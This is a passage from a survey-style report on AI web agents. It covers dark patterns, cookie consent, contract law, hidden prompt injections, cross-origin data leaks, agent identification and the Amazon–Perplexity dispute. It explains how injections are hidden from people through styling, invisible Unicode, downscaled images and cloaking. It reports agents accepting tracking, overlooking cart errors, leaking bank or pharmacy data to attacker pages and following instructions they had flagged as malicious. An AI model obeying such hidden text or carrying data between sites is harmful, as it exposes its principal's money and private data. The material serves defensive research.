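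When agents noticed a problem, they often left it alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw that a consent box for sharing personal information was already ticked and concluded that it didn't need to do anything. In another task, it noticed a duplicate item in the cart and went to the checkout anyway. In the same situation, 70% of the people in the study noticed the extra item and corrected the order.

Tang and colleagues also asked 22 people to do eight of the tasks alone and to supervise OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. People did better as supervisors on ten of the 16 dark patterns, equally well on four and worse on two. For example, supervision raised the share who avoided a harmful default setting from 33% to 80%. Supervisors often succeeded by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. But they noticed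 slightly fewer of the dark patterns than when working alone, because they tended to look only at what the agent had selected.

Newer models still fall for many of these designs. In *Before Acting, Change the State*, Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on two existing sets of websites, with and without Veer, a program they wrote to check each action before the agent takes it. For example, if an online shop has added a warranty to the cart, Veer removes it before the agent checks out.

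| Test | Dark patterns that succeeded, no defence | With Veer |
|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one dark pattern | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| TrickyArena, several dark patterns | 54.4% | 14.7% |
| WebDecept, shopping tasks | 37.5% | 0.3% |

Veer also reduced task completion on WebDecept from 47.6% to 41.0%, partly because some test pages specified no safe way to finish. Veer compares the result of each action with what the principal requested, so it might also have stopped the *ScamWorld* agents from paying unexpected fees.

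### Cookie banners and terms of service

A cookie banner is meant to let a person decide whether a site may track them. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) recorded how an agent running on a small open model handled these banners on 445 live websites. They had told it to dismiss anything that blocked the page. Of its 273 clicks on consent banners, 201 explicitly accepted tracking, 47 pressed a vaguer button such as "OK", 23 opened the settings, and only one rejected tracking.

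In the ten seconds after the agent gave consent, sites loaded scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page. The instruction to dismiss obstacles probably encouraged the agent to accept, because accepting is often the quickest way to close a banner. Sakib and colleagues recommend that developers let users choose how their agent answers consent requests.

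The agent also encountered more trackers than people did, but this may have more to do with how long it stayed on each page than with consent. On pages that both visited, it recorded 1.7 times as many tracking organisations as 26 human participants. The agent typically stayed on a page for about 27 seconds, while people left after seven. When the researchers counted only the trackers that appeared within the time people stayed, the difference disappeared. They did not record which banners the people accepted, and they ran the test from the US, where banners are less common than in Europe.

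In the tests by Tang and colleagues, Claude's computer-use agent asked the user before accepting terms of service, and Operator also asked before creating an account or sharing the user's location. The four agents built on Browser Use had no such safeguard.

Asking for consent once may not be enough for a long task. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a single request can lead to many smaller actions across several services and other agents. If the user withdraws consent halfway through, another agent may continue because the withdrawal has not reached it, and some services may already have stored the data. But if users were asked about every action, they would get used to the requests and stop paying attention, as they have with cookie banners.

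### Notice and contracts in law

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, allows software to make contracts. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they agreed to. A person and an electronic agent can also form a contract. A party therefore can't escape its agent's contract simply by showing that no human read it.

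Section 14 leaves the question of which terms the contract includes to ordinary contract law. US courts usually ask whether a website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and whether the user clearly agreed to them. To judge conspicuousness, they consider factors such as the size and colour of the text and how close it was to the button the user clicks. These factors affect whether a person looking at the screen notices the terms, but an agent that reads the page's code receives pale grey text as easily as a headline.

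It is also unclear whether the law would treat the principal as knowing what the agent has read. When a human employee learns something relevant to their job, the law generally treats the employer as knowing it too. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, classifies computer programs as tools, not legal agents. A website could argue that the principal's software received its terms, and the principal could reply that no person had notice of them.

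A 2004 case, *Register.com v. Verio*, comes close to this situation. Verio used software to collect data from Register.com, which sent its terms with each answer. A federal appeals court held that Verio had accepted the terms by continuing to take the data. But Verio admitted that it knew about the terms, so the case doesn't settle what happens when only the software has received them.

The same model law lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with a company's automated system, if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error and the person acts promptly. The rule refers to errors by an individual, so someone whose agent accidentally ordered ten washing machines would have to persuade a court that the rule also covers errors by their software.

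Data protection law raises a similar problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be specific, informed and unambiguous. An agent that accepts a consent banner just to dismiss it hardly shows that its principal was informed. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' consent, reported in April 2026 that the EU AI Office had issued no technical guidance on consent in transactions between agents. In the US, *Advertising to Agents* (2026) leaves open whether the FTC's guidance on endorsements and search ads applies to the descriptions companies write to attract agents to their tools.

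The agent's provider may not owe the principal much either. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that conversational AI should have a fiduciary duty, such as a lawyer's legal duty to put a client's interests first and disclose conflicts of interest. No such duty currently applies, so an assistant could favour an advertiser without the principal knowing.

### Could agents make disclosures work better?

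Disclosures often fail to inform people even when no agent is involved. At 238 words a minute, reading an 8,000-word privacy policy takes 34 minutes, and few people are likely to spend that long before buying a pair of shoes. When the participants in Tang and colleagues' study worked alone, 80% missed information that one website had disguised as irrelevant. An agent should therefore be compared with a hurried person rather than with someone who reads everything.

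An agent can read the whole policy each time and compare it with what its principal wants. *Anumati* points out that agents could evaluate terms clause by clause and record their reasoning, but that current consent systems don't prompt them to. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that answers routine consent requests by its user's preferences, refers unclear or risky ones to the user, and lets the user review its decisions. If a site demands too much even with minimal consent, the agent would suggest an alternative.

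This could be an improvement, but Freiberger's agent is only a proposal, and it would have to choose well which terms to report. An agent that passes on every term leaves its principal with 8,000 words to read. If it makes 20 purchases a week and reports three facts about each, the principal receives 60 facts a week and may soon stop reading them. If it reports too little, the principal may never learn about the resort fee.

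None of the experiments in this section follows a fact from a website to a real principal's decision. Allouah and colleagues measured what agents chose but not what they told anyone. Li and colleagues examined the agents' messages, but with simulated customers. The supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study were real people, but they watched recordings of purchases that weren't their own.

A better test would have people use agents for purchases with their own money. Researchers could randomly add facts to the sites, some important, such as a €25 fee, and some trivial. Just before payment, they could ask each principal what they know about the purchase and calculate two shares:

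$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{important facts the principal knows}}{\text{important facts on the site}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{important facts the agent reported}}{\text{all facts the agent reported}}$$

High recall would show that the important facts reach the principal, and high precision that the agent adds few trivial ones. A second group shopping on the same sites without agents would show whether people learn more when they read the pages themselves. Researchers could also compare how often principals cancel with and without the fee, to find out whether they hear about it early enough to act on it.

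Whether disclosures still inform anyone could change with every new model. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. A regulator that relied on agents to pass on disclosures would have to test them again after each update.

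## What can a web page tell an agent that a person would never notice?

People often judge whether a web page, an email or a picture is safe by looking at it. This works as a safety control for people because text they can't see can't mislead them. But an AI agent can read text that never appears on the screen, so a page that looks harmless to the person using the agent can still contain a prompt injection. Thousands of web pages already contain hidden text meant for AI systems. Most of it is meant to disrupt them or keep them away, and models rarely obey it, but a few pages try to make agents pay money.

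### Ways to hide text from people

The simplest way to hide text from a person is to style it. A page can show the text in white on a white background, shrink it to nothing, place it far outside the window or cover it with a picture. The words remain in the DOM, so an agent that reads the page's code may still receive them. A person also can't distinguish white from a shade just below it, but the two have different values in a screenshot, so a model might be able to read text that faint.

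Web pages also come with text that browsers never display, such as programmers' comments, descriptions for search engines and the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. An agent that reads the raw HTTP response may receive all of it.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape. Some correspond to ordinary letters, so a string of them can carry a message. A person sees nothing, but the model still receives the numbers. *Fooling AI agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page whose creator had put invisible characters between the letters of ordinary words. The words looked normal to a person, but a filter searching for them would miss them.

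Many AI systems shrink large pictures before passing them to a model, which can change what the pictures show. The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep one pixel from each block. Going from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 keeps one pixel in 16. By altering only the pixels that will be kept, an attacker can make text appear in the small version, while a person looking at the large version sees at most faint noise. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to know which method the system uses. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks of this kind on several Google Gemini products in 2025.

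A website can also send agents a different page from the one it sends people. Software often identifies itself when it requests a page, and its behaviour gives further clues, as Kang and colleagues showed with their test pages. The instructions to the agent can then be in large black letters, because a person who opens the same address won't receive them. This method relies on people assuming that everyone who visits an address gets the same page, rather than on the limits of their eyesight.

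### What researchers have found on the web

In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google's security team searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Software first looked for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then helped separate real prompt injection attempts from articles about the subject, and people checked the results.

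The team found pranks, advertising and requests to add context to AI summaries. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the number of cases, so the increase may be from a small base. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot and confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses. They found more using two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions, some with more than one purpose.

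| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or degrade its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or website | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The most common instruction was for AI systems to return random numbers. Just over half of the instructions were in response headers. Of the instructions whose visibility the researchers could determine, 98% were invisible to people. Their definition of invisible is somewhat broad, because it includes text with less contrast than accessibility guidelines require, and most people can read medium grey text that just misses that minimum. But more than three-quarters of the invisible instructions were in places that browsers never display, so a stricter definition would not change the result much.

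Unit 42 found in its own monitoring data that 37.8% of injected instructions were in plain, visible text, sometimes in a page's footer, where few people look. The share of hidden text may be lower partly because Unit 42's categories do not include response headers. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 does not say how many pages these percentages are based on.

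Some of Unit 42's examples involve money. One page told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and another tried to make them buy running shoes. A page selling "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two further campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler. In one, attackers used a fake documentation page for a Python library to disguise a payment scam. They had raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them.

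To find out whether such instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages, each in four formats.

| What the model received | Obeyed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

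Plain text was the most dangerous format because extracting it removes the markup that shows an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like any other sentence. Small models obeyed 8% of the instructions in this format. The rates for HTML and raw responses were low partly because some pages were too long for the model. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

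These rates are far below the 80 to 100% that Shapira and colleagues achieved. Most instructions on the live web tell the model to ignore its task, whereas Shapira and colleagues disguised theirs as help with the task, for example as a system note recommending another page "for a more complete analysis". The models in the summary test also had no tools, so the results don't show how often an agent would have acted on an instruction.

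Both Common Crawl studies would miss instructions that a site sends only to agents, since the archive's crawler would probably receive the harmless page. They also searched for known phrases, which invisible characters can break up. The true number of hidden instructions is probably higher than the studies found, but nobody knows by how much.

### The same-origin policy

A hidden instruction can do more damage if the agent also has data from other websites. Browsers have kept websites apart since 1995 with the same-origin policy. A page's origin has three parts, its scheme (such as https), its host name and its port number:

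$$o(w) = (\text{scheme}(w),\ \text{host}(w),\ \text{port}(w))$$

Under the same-origin policy, a script on one web page can read data from another only if both pages have the same origin, meaning the same protocol, domain and port. If someone has a bank and a forum open in two tabs, a script on the forum can't read the bank balance. The policy also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many pages do with advertisements.

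A person can still copy the balance and paste it into the forum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, explain that this does not violate the policy, because the person knowingly chose to make the transfer. The policy therefore assumes that only a person carries information between tabs. An agent can also carry information, because text from the bank's page stays in the agent's history when it moves on to the forum. No script reads across origins, so the browser finds nothing to block. Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, raise a similar concern about how browsers run different sites in separate processes, since agents often have to work across sites.

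### The University of Washington study

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode, which lets it act on pages.

| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads hidden elements | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into pages when asked |
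|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Yes | No | Asks to switch mode |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

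An agent that can read another site's frame and type into the page can break the same-origin policy. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a summary of a page. An instruction on the page tells the agent to include the contents of a frame from another site, then enter the summary in a form that automatically sends it to the attacker.

The researchers showed that a web page could use Atlas in agent mode to steal data from a frame displayed inside it. A frame could also steal data from the page around it, which is more worrying. Banks and similar sites usually prevent other sites from displaying their private pages in a frame, but many sites with private data display other companies' advertisements in frames.

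Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also met the conditions for the attack, but the researchers, who had not tried to develop sophisticated injections, found none that worked on them. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. In the study's basic test, the user told the agent to do what the page instructed, which is easier than misleading an agent that has been given a different task. Kohlbrenner still concluded that "browser agents aren't ready for the public", according to the University of Washington.

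An agent can also mix up information from different websites in its memory, even without an injected instruction. When the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional person called Alice liked, it combined answers from several pages it had visited earlier. If it had visited a fake bank site with a false phone number, it might later give the user that number as the bank's.

### How often agents carry data across

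Wang and colleagues tested whether a web page could extract private data from an agent's history. The agent first did a task on a page with private data, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then visited a page where the attacker had disguised a request for those data as ordinary content. The researchers built most of the pages themselves and counted only exact copies of the requested data as leaks.

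Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked it in 92 of 150, so the lack of a working injection in the Washington study didn't mean Comet was safe. The type of page also mattered. BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, leaked data into Google Forms in 98% of runs but into Reddit comments in only 20%, probably because entering personal details seems like a normal part of filling in a form.

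Agents sometimes moved data between sites even when no attacker was involved. In one test, the user asked BrowserOS to summarise a page and write the summary in a text box on it. The page displayed private data from another site in a frame, and every time, the agent copied some of that data into the box. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other with no injected instruction, it never leaked anything.

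Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Wang and colleagues built a version of this, SOPGuard, into BrowserOS. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin, and any text the agent produces from that material carries the same labels. If the agent tries to enter text labeled as coming from a bank into a forum, the software stops and prompts the user.

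SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero, increased running time by 2 to 6% and had no statistically significant effect on how well the agent did its tasks. But data can still move between sites if the user clicks "yes", and people approve nearly all permission requests from Claude Code. SOPGuard's requests should be easier to judge because they appear only when data are about to cross between sites. Someone who often asks an agent to copy details from emails into booking forms would still see many requests.

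### Showing people what the agent reads

People could see a page's hidden text if they could see everything the agent receives. Firefox AI Mode comes close to showing them this. When the user clicks "Summarize page", the browser displays the exact prompt it sends to the model, including the page's text.

Few people will read the text an agent takes in. An average web page takes about seven minutes to read, so an agent that reads 50 pages for one task would give its principal almost six hours of text to check. Firefox's agent was the least risky in the Washington study, mainly because it can't click, type or read frames. A successful injection could spoil its summary but couldn't make it send an email.

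Showing a person only the differences between what the agent receives and what is on the screen would help. But an ordinary page has harmless hidden text, such as menus and collapsed panels, and the person would still have to search through it for an attack.

Showing users what the model receives works much better for resized pictures. Trail of Bits recommended that systems display the shrunken picture, which users can check at a glance. If nobody is there to look, a system can instead reject pictures that are too large and pass the rest on unchanged.

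### Giving the agent only what is on the screen

Software can also remove everything that a person could not see. A perfect filter of this kind would have removed 98% of the instructions whose visibility was known in the data from Khodayari and colleagues, but it would have left more than a third of those counted by Unit 42.

Attackers can respond by making their instructions visible, as Shapira and colleagues did, including as text inside images. In the Washington study, Comet did not read hidden elements but still leaked data in most of the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A person might notice a strange comment on the page, but only if they are watching.

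Filtering also removes useful information. Websites often include text that only screen readers announce, such as a description of a picture or a label for a button that shows only an icon. A blind person's agent may need this text, and other agents use it to identify buttons. The filter would also remove delivery terms in a collapsed panel until the agent opened the panel. If the filter keeps text meant for screen readers, an attacker can hide instructions in it. Screen readers also announce some text that is invisible only because of its colour or position, so a blind person may hear an instruction that a sighted person would miss.

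Removing invisible characters can also damage legitimate text. Persian uses one to control how letters join, and another combines several symbols into a single emoji in many cases. A filter that deletes them all would misspell Persian words and split a family emoji into separate people. None of these studies measured how much a strict filter would harm accessibility.

### Limiting what each element can do

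INTACT, Iqbal's system from the first section, lets the model read hidden text but limits what that text can cause. It works in three steps:

1. It records which company's script created or changed each element. Browsers treat whatever a script writes into a page as the site's own content, and on 1,270 real pages this misattributed 58.7% of the elements from third parties.
2. It shows the model one element at a time, along with the principal's request and a list of the actions chosen so far. The model never sees the text of other elements when it decides what to do with this one.
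3. Software outside the model allows only actions that the element supports, and asks the principal before acting on anything from a third party.

A payment company could add an off-screen field to its card form whose label asks for the names of the items in the shopping cart. On a test page like this, with two items in the cart, a conventional agent typed in both names. INTACT could not, because its model's input did not include the cart when it reached the field.

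In the larger test, Iqbal told the model to obey injected instructions so the results would not depend on how well it resisted them. The table shows the attacks on the site's own elements or data. For INTACT, it counts the attacks that reached the point where the principal might be asked for consent.

| What the attacker's text asked for | Where the text was | Conventional agent | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
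| A click on another element | In the page itself | 75.3% | 0.8% |
| A click on another element | In a frame | 78.3% | 2.5% |
| Data typed into the attacker's own field | In the page itself | 79.2% | 43.3% |
| Data typed into the attacker's own field | In a frame | 67.5% | 4.6% |

The 43.3% figure is less alarming than it looks because, in most of these cases, the model only tried to click the attacker's "Continue" button, which resembled the next step of a form. It never copied the requested data from the page.

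Other systems hide or restrict content labelled untrusted, then show the model the rest of the page as a whole. This works only if the labels are right. Iqbal cites a test of one such system in which a single mislabelled element raised the attackers' success rate from zero to 6%, close to the 8% for a prompt-based defence.

INTACT's main drawback is that it plans slowly. Planning a task took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional agent, because the model made 55 calls instead of one. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds but has not built that version. The extra calls cost only about a quarter of a cent per task.

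Isolation also makes some tasks harder. An agent that sees one price at a time can't pick the cheapest. A language model rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional agent's. About a third of the ratings were inconclusive, and Iqbal did not carry out any of the plans, so the effect on finished tasks is unknown.

INTACT would have asked for consent in 112 of 1,091 ordinary tasks, about half of them because of a cookie or privacy dialog. That is few enough that people might read the requests. INTACT keeps the labels meant for screen readers, but it won't click a custom-built button unless the site has marked it as a button for assistive software. Agents would therefore have trouble on sites that blind people already find hard to use.

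INTACT depends on the site's operator being honest, so it does not protect against a malicious site that serves agents a different page from the one people see. It also doesn't cover attacks that span several pages, such as leaking bank account data into a form on another site. Stopping those requires something like SOPGuard's labels, which follow data from one site to the next.

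## Can a website recognise agents openly instead of testing for humans?

A website can reliably recognise an AI agent if the operator signs the agent's requests. But signing is voluntary, and a signature identifies the operator without identifying the principal or showing what the principal has allowed.

CAPTCHAs and risk scores are meant to tell people from programs, a distinction that matters less to many sites than it used to. A hotel wants bookings from a guest's agent but wants to keep out a script that tries stolen passwords, and both are programs. Tests for humans also reward agents that pass as people, like those in *Broken Gates* that got through by using a trusted Google account. The hotel would learn more by asking whose agent it is and what it is allowed to do.

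### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing automated requests. Meunier and Major, engineers at Cloudflare and Google, wrote its current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). They argue that sites can't rely on the usual signs of identity, because any program can copy the name another program sends in its User-Agent header, and internet addresses on cloud platforms pass from one customer to the next.

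Suppose a company called Roamer runs a travel agent, and the agent wants to open a page on a hotel's site.

1. Roamer creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. Before each request, the agent's software puts together a short text with the hotel's host name, the address of Roamer's keys, the time, an expiry time, the key's identifier and the label "web-bot-auth". It signs this text with the private key.
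3. The software sends the request with three extra headers. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the address of the keys.
4. The hotel's server fetches Roamer's public key, stores it for later visits and checks the signature.
5. The server applies the hotel's own policy. It might allow searches, limit their number, or block Roamer altogether.

If $m$ is the text, $k$ the private key and $K$ the public key, the agent sends

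$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k(m)$$

and the server accepts the signature if $\text{Verify}_K(m, \sigma)$ succeeds. An impostor can put Roamer's address in the header, but can't produce a matching signature without the private key.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds one of Roamer's keys signed that text. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again with a new one. The draft isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

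The draft also leaves out the principal, and it warns against tying keys to individual people. If 10,000 guests use Roamer, the hotel receives the same identity for all of them. A limit of one request a second for Roamer would allow each guest one request every 2.8 hours, and one abusive guest could get everyone blocked. To set a quota for each principal, the hotel would need a login or something similar.

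Someone who obtains a signed request, for example from a server's logs, may be able to reuse the signature. If the signature covers only the host name, it works for any page and any action on that site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of at most 24 hours, and its sample request is valid for about three hours. Cloudflare recommends roughly one minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, a practitioner's guide. Agents can also sign the page's address and the content they send, so that a signature for reading a page can't be reused to post a comment.

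A stolen private key is a bigger problem because the draft has no way to revoke one. Roamer can delete the public key from its file, but a site that has stored a copy of the file will accept the thief's signatures until it refreshes its copy. The draft's sample file lets sites keep a copy for a day.

### Where the standard stands

Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, then set up a working group. The group missed its deadline for submitting the specification for approval, which *web-bot-auth* lists as 30 April 2026. The group's September 2026 draft is still labelled version 00 and expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

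A companion proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which operators state an agent's identity, purpose and expected number of requests. A site could compare the card with the agent's behaviour.

Cloudflare and other companies that sell bot detection already check signatures, and OpenAI signs the requests of its cloud-based ChatGPT Agent. But *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that don't sign. People's browsers don't sign either, so a site can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is a person or an agent.

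### Detecting agents that don't sign

*FP-Agent*, published in May 2026, tested whether a site can recognise agents without their cooperation. The researchers built a website that recorded each visitor's browser settings, typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Seven agents each completed 1,000 trials, divided between booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum. The agents were the four that don't sign, plus ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Manus. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers.

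The agents were easy to tell from the students. Every agent's mouse pointer jumped straight to each click instead of moving across the page. Manus averaged 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

The researchers trained classifiers to identify which agent was visiting, or whether the visitor was a person. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores out of 100, first on tasks included in their training and then on a task that was not.

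| Information used | Familiar tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and device | 82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 99.9 | 63 to 80 |
| Both | 100 | 93 to 97 |

The combined scores on new tasks are probably too high. The agents used the same few computers and cloud systems throughout, while the students used their own, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the laboratory's machines. Browser settings help less on the open web, where a local agent runs on the same kinds of computer that people use.

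Even a perfect score leaves room for mistakes about people. The test set contained about 109 recordings of students. With no errors in $n$ independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{109} \approx 2.8\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. On a site with a million human visitors, that would be up to 28,000 people. The recordings are not fully independent, since each student made several, so the uncertainty is greater still. People who navigate by keyboard or voice, or whose password manager fills in forms, may also look more like agents than the students did.

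Wang and colleagues compared their classifier, FP-Agent, with Cloudflare's free bot controls. Of the seven agents, the Cloudflare controls fully blocked only Manus. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the block probably worked because Manus identifies itself. The comparison favours FP-Agent, because it was trained on those same agents, and doesn't cover Cloudflare's paid products.

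An agent's developer could defeat this kind of detection by adding irregular pauses between keystrokes and moving the pointer along a curve. Claude for Chrome normally fills in a text field all at once, but it typed one key at a time when the researchers asked it to. Software trained to move a mouse has already passed reCAPTCHA v3. Such detection is itself a human-calibrated control, because it depends on programs being faster and more regular than people.

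Sites can accept signatures from operators they know and run detection on everyone else. But if sites mostly block agents that sign, developers have a reason to make their agents imitate people instead.

### Does robots.txt apply to an agent with a user?

The robots.txt file, introduced in 1994, was the web's first way for sites to address automated visitors openly. The IETF made it a formal standard in 2022. The file lists the pages that each named crawler should avoid, but under the standard these rules are not a form of access authorisation, so the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores them.

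Perplexity's documentation states that PerplexityBot, which collects pages for its search index, follows robots.txt, while Perplexity-User, which fetches a page when someone asks a question, generally ignores it. The reasoning is that a person chose to visit the page, as they would with a browser. Google takes the same position on fetches that its users trigger. Anthropic, by contrast, lets sites use robots.txt to refuse visits that Claude makes for a user.

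The argument is convincing when someone asks an agent to read one article. It is weaker when someone asks an agent to check 5,000 property listings every hour, because the site then has to handle as much traffic as a crawler would create, even though a person requested it. A site may also object that an AI company could keep a copy of the page to answer other people's questions, whereas a browser shows it to one reader. A rule based on how many requests are made and how the text is later used would address these concerns more directly than one based on who started the visit.

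A site often can't name an agent in robots.txt, because many browsing agents send the same User-Agent text as ordinary Chrome. Web Bot Auth could provide a name, since a signature can tie an agent to a domain.

### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves when they enter customers' accounts. Perplexity's Comet doesn't, and sends the same User-Agent text as Chrome. When Amazon put up a barrier, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it, according to Amazon's complaint as reported by PPC Land. Amazon sued in November 2025 and accused Perplexity of computer fraud.

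Amazon (2025) argued in a letter shortly before the lawsuit that undisclosed agents put customers' private data at risk. Comet's leaks in the prompt injection tests show that this risk is real. Perplexity replied in a blog post, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), that Amazon was more interested in showing people ads and sponsored results.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* sides with users who want control over how they shop. An agent can skip sponsored products and rank the rest by the user's preferences, which may not suit Amazon. The post also notes that browsers have long imitated one another because sites disable features for those they don't recognise. Chrome's User-Agent text, for example, includes "Mozilla" and "Safari". This explains why a new browser might copy Chrome's text, but it doesn't answer Amazon's point that a shop can't take extra care with agents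 it can't identify.

In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its AI agent, Comet, from shopping on Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order about a week later and overturned it on 4 August. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using Comet as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or Californian computer crime law.

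Perplexity had similarly argued that nobody thinks Apple is accessing Amazon when someone shops there with Safari, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*. The comparison fits an agent on the customer's computer better than one in the cloud, where the provider's own machines contact the shop, so a court could decide differently about a cloud agent.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (September 2026). The case is now back in the district court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

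Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Muse users saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated terms they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself, but could evidently recognise it anyway. The appeals court's ruling doesn't prevent such blocks, because the court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the computer crime laws.

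### Proof that a person is behind a request

A site may not care which company runs an agent as long as a real person is behind it and each person gets only one share. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential for this purpose. The two main requirements are that an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and that sites can't use it to identify the person or track them across sites.

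The issuer first checks that the applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, for example by inspecting a passport. World, a company that issues such credentials, scans people's irises. The person's phone then stores a secret number $s$. For each website $w$, it calculates a pseudonym

$$n_w = H(s, w)$$

where $H$ is a hash function. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. The same person always has the same pseudonym on one site, so the site can count their requests across several accounts. On another site the pseudonym is different, and the two sites can't match them.

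If a principal's agent could present this proof, an attacker with 50 accounts would need 50 people's credentials to get 50 people's quotas. This would make large attacks more expensive but not impossible, since some people would sell or rent their credentials. If a credential rented for $5 a month, renting one for each of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found would have cost $120,000 a month. A site that accepts credentials from several issuers also gives an extra quota to anyone who has enrolled with more than one.

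The credential shows that a person enrolled at some point, not that they know what their agent is doing now. A misled agent could present that person's credential to a scam site as easily as to an honest one.

### Signed spending mandates

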